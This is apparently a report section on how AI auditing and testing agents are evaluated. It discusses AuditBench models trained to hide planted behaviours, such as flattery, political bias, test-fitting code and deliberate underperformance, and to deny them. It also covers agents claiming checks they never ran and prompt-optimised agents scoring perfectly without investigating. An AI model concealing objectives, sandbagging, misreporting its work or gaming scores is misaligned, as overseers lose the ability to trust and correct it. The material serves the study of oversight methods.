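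In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the way its training rewarded it and to conceal that objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams of human auditors who investigated the model found the objective. They also mention a less successful experiment from 2025, in which the models' replies alone weren't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Human auditors are scarce and can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger version for AI agents.

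Researchers planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models. The behaviours included flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents that described it and half from conversations that demonstrated it. All were then trained not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the behaviour at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

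| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a technique meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that wrote varied openings for the model to complete | 58.0% |

The way the researchers planted the behaviour mattered as much as the tools. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training. An evaluator's score is therefore hard to interpret unless other evaluators have tested the same models.

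The agent also neglected leads when there was no piece rate to distract it. One model wrote answers to fit particular tests and presented them as complete solutions to programming problems. A tool that reads a model's internal activity pointed to the format of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of following this up. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a text-completion tool, the agent never used it.

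Planted flaws also need checking, because an evaluator who misses a behaviour that hardly ever appears may have done nothing wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues report that every AuditBench model showed its planted behaviour more strongly than the original model without that training. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter test to 13 of these models, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its replies to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model.

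Some of the models should have no planted flaw, because otherwise an evaluator who always reports one will look perfect. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor that didn't know the answer read replies from an untrained model and correctly concluded that the model had no hidden quirk only about half the time.

Kaur shows how these false alarms make a clean result weaker evidence of safety. If a search reports danger in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a clean result is nine times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. If false alarms raise that 10% to 85%, a clean result is only 1.5 times as likely from a safe model. Even this calculation overstates the evidence if a dangerous model behaves better when it detects a test.

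### Paying for planted flaws

A client that can measure part of probing will be tempted to pay for it, and the multitask model then applies again within probing. Suppose an hour spent searching for flaws of the planted kind is worth 8 to the client, because some real dangers resemble them, and an hour of other probing is worth 10. With a displacement rate of 0.5, the break-even rule supports a bonus equivalent to 8 − 0.5 × 10 = 3 an hour. In the earlier two-task example, a bonus rate of 3 reduced the unpaid task by 30%. But both kinds of search use the same skills and hours, so the displacement rate may well be close to 1, and the rule supports no bonus when that rate is above 0.8.

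The results with Petri show what a narrower search can miss, although nobody in that experiment received a bonus. Petri's standard scenarios mostly give a model a chance to commit serious sabotage. With the Petri transcripts, the agent identified models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But it identified models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri. Testers who know which flaws earn a bonus could narrow their search similarly.

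A bonus for finding planted flaws can also penalise an auditor who discovers a real one. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks their models already had, so an auditor could find a genuine problem and still fail to name the planted one. A client should give credit for any confirmed finding, vary the kinds of flaw it plants and keep them secret. As with expert reviews, it is probably safer to use the scores as evidence when renewing a contract than to base a bonus on them.

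### When AI agents do the testing

AI testing agents make counts of runs and prompts even less informative. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 prompts overnight and the two people on the team read 200 of the replies the next day. The log shows 10,000 prompts, but the team has read only 2% of the replies. A client who wants to know about human effort should ask which transcripts someone read and what the team changed as a result.

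The agent's report is a poor substitute for its log. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) examined records of agents solving mathematics problems and distinguished cases where the agent used a tool to recheck an answer from cases where it only claimed to have checked. A client who looks only at whether the final answer is right would miss this difference. One run isn't enough to judge an agent either, since when one model was rerun under identical conditions, its answer changed between correct and incorrect on 8% of questions.

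Agreement between similar agents is also weak evidence that they have found every problem. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), separate copies of the model Fable 5 audited a lead analyst's work. One copy disproved the analyst's central claim about an early trial, so such audits can be useful. But the researchers worried that copies of one model would overlook the same problems, and repeated two main analyses with a different family of models.

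*Gym-Anything* (2026) compared audits by the model that had done the work with audits by a different model. Across ten software applications, the other model found an average of 2.1 additional problems per test environment, mostly of low or moderate severity. In the three applications described in detail, both kinds of audit found all the serious problems. Ten copies of an agent therefore shouldn't count as ten independent teams in a capture–recapture estimate.

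### A distortion index for trained agents

Wang and Huang apply the multitask model to trained AI agents and propose a distortion index, which compares the weight an agent gives each part of its work with the weight its designers would want. The agent in their model behaves as if it were pursuing a mixture of its training reward and its designers' aims. The reward's share is λ, a number between 0 and 1.

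For a part of the work with true value w and reward weight r, the index is

D = λ·r/w + (1 − λ)

If the reward doesn't cover that part, r is zero and the index is 1 − λ, the lowest possible value.

Suppose writing test cases and following up odd replies are equally valuable, but the reward gives test cases twice their true value and follow-up nothing. If λ is 0.5, the index is 1.5 for test cases and 0.5 for follow-up. If results grow with the square root of effort, the agent spends 90% of its effort on test cases and 10% on follow-up, whereas its designers would want an equal split.

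Wang and Huang's proof that the agent neglects whatever the reward doesn't cover follows quite directly from their assumption that the agent gives those parts less than their full weight. To tell whether a task gets too much or too little effort, its index has to be compared with those of the other tasks. Wang and Huang claim that when all parts respond to effort in the same way, an index above 1 means too much effort and one below 1 means too little, but this isn't always true. If three equally valuable tasks have the same square-root returns and indices of 2.5, 1.1 and 0.5, the task with an index of 1.1 gets only 16% of the effort, although its fair share is a third, because the agent favours the first task so strongly.

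They also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because tools can interact. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. If a fixed share of these pairs creates something new to check, and the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the reward covers a shrinking fraction of the work. The assumption of a fixed share would not fit an agent that uses only a few of its tools together.

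All of this is still theory. Using the index requires an estimate of λ, which Wang and Huang suggest getting by comparing how an agent behaves with and without evaluation. A developer with access to the reward model may be able to calculate the reward weights easily, but a client who hires a finished testing agent usually can't see them.

### Will an agent pay to reveal a hazard?

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, July 2026) tested how language models respond when useful work lowers their own score and mainly benefits someone else. Two agents each choose from a list of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. An agent can't discover its own unsafe option, but its partner can by incurring a query cost and giving up an easy question worth 0.35 points. The partner can then post a warning.

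One experiment used a scripted partner so that a query always led to team success, worth 1 point in total. Malenfant varied the query cost and the querying agent's share of the point. An agent that cares only about its own score should query when its share exceeds 0.35 plus the query cost. At a query cost of 0.10, it should query only if it gets more than 45% of the point, although the team gains from the query however the point is split.

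Three models switched close to the predicted share. Each model made 3,015 decisions. The table shows how often these three queried when their share was slightly below, at or slightly above the break-even point.

| Model | Just below | At break-even | Just above | Average error in the predicted switching point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% | 0.013 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% | 0.030 |
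| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% | 0.024 |

Some models also queried when doing so lowered their own score. Fable 5 did this in 97.9% of such decisions and Opus 4.8 in 46.3%, even though Opus 4.8 switched close to the predicted share. Both correctly identified which choice scored higher, and their written explanations sometimes mentioned the loss and gave priority to the other agent's safety.

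This generosity did not carry over to the full game, where both agents made their own choices. Fable 5 queried 55.6% of the time when queries were free and 5.6% when they cost 0.15, and its teams never succeeded at any query cost. GPT-5.6 Sol's query rate fell from 98.9% at a cost of 0.15 to 4.4% at 0.40. If an agent reports hazards at its own expense in one setting, a client can't safely assume it will do so in another.

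The experiments are closer to a test of pay than Wang and Huang's theorem is, but the agents were playing for points described in a prompt, not evaluating a model. The game also tests a problem of shared credit more than one of unmeasured tasks. Still, some agents stopped looking for a hazard when they would lose more points by searching than they would gain, even though they understood that the team would benefit.

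Malenfant also used software to optimise the agents' prompts for high scores. For one model, Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the main version of the game, the unsafe option always looked the most valuable, so agents with the new prompt could avoid it without investigating. Team success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it. Likewise, if a client always plants flaws in the same sort of place, an agent that has stopped looking anywhere else could still get a perfect score.
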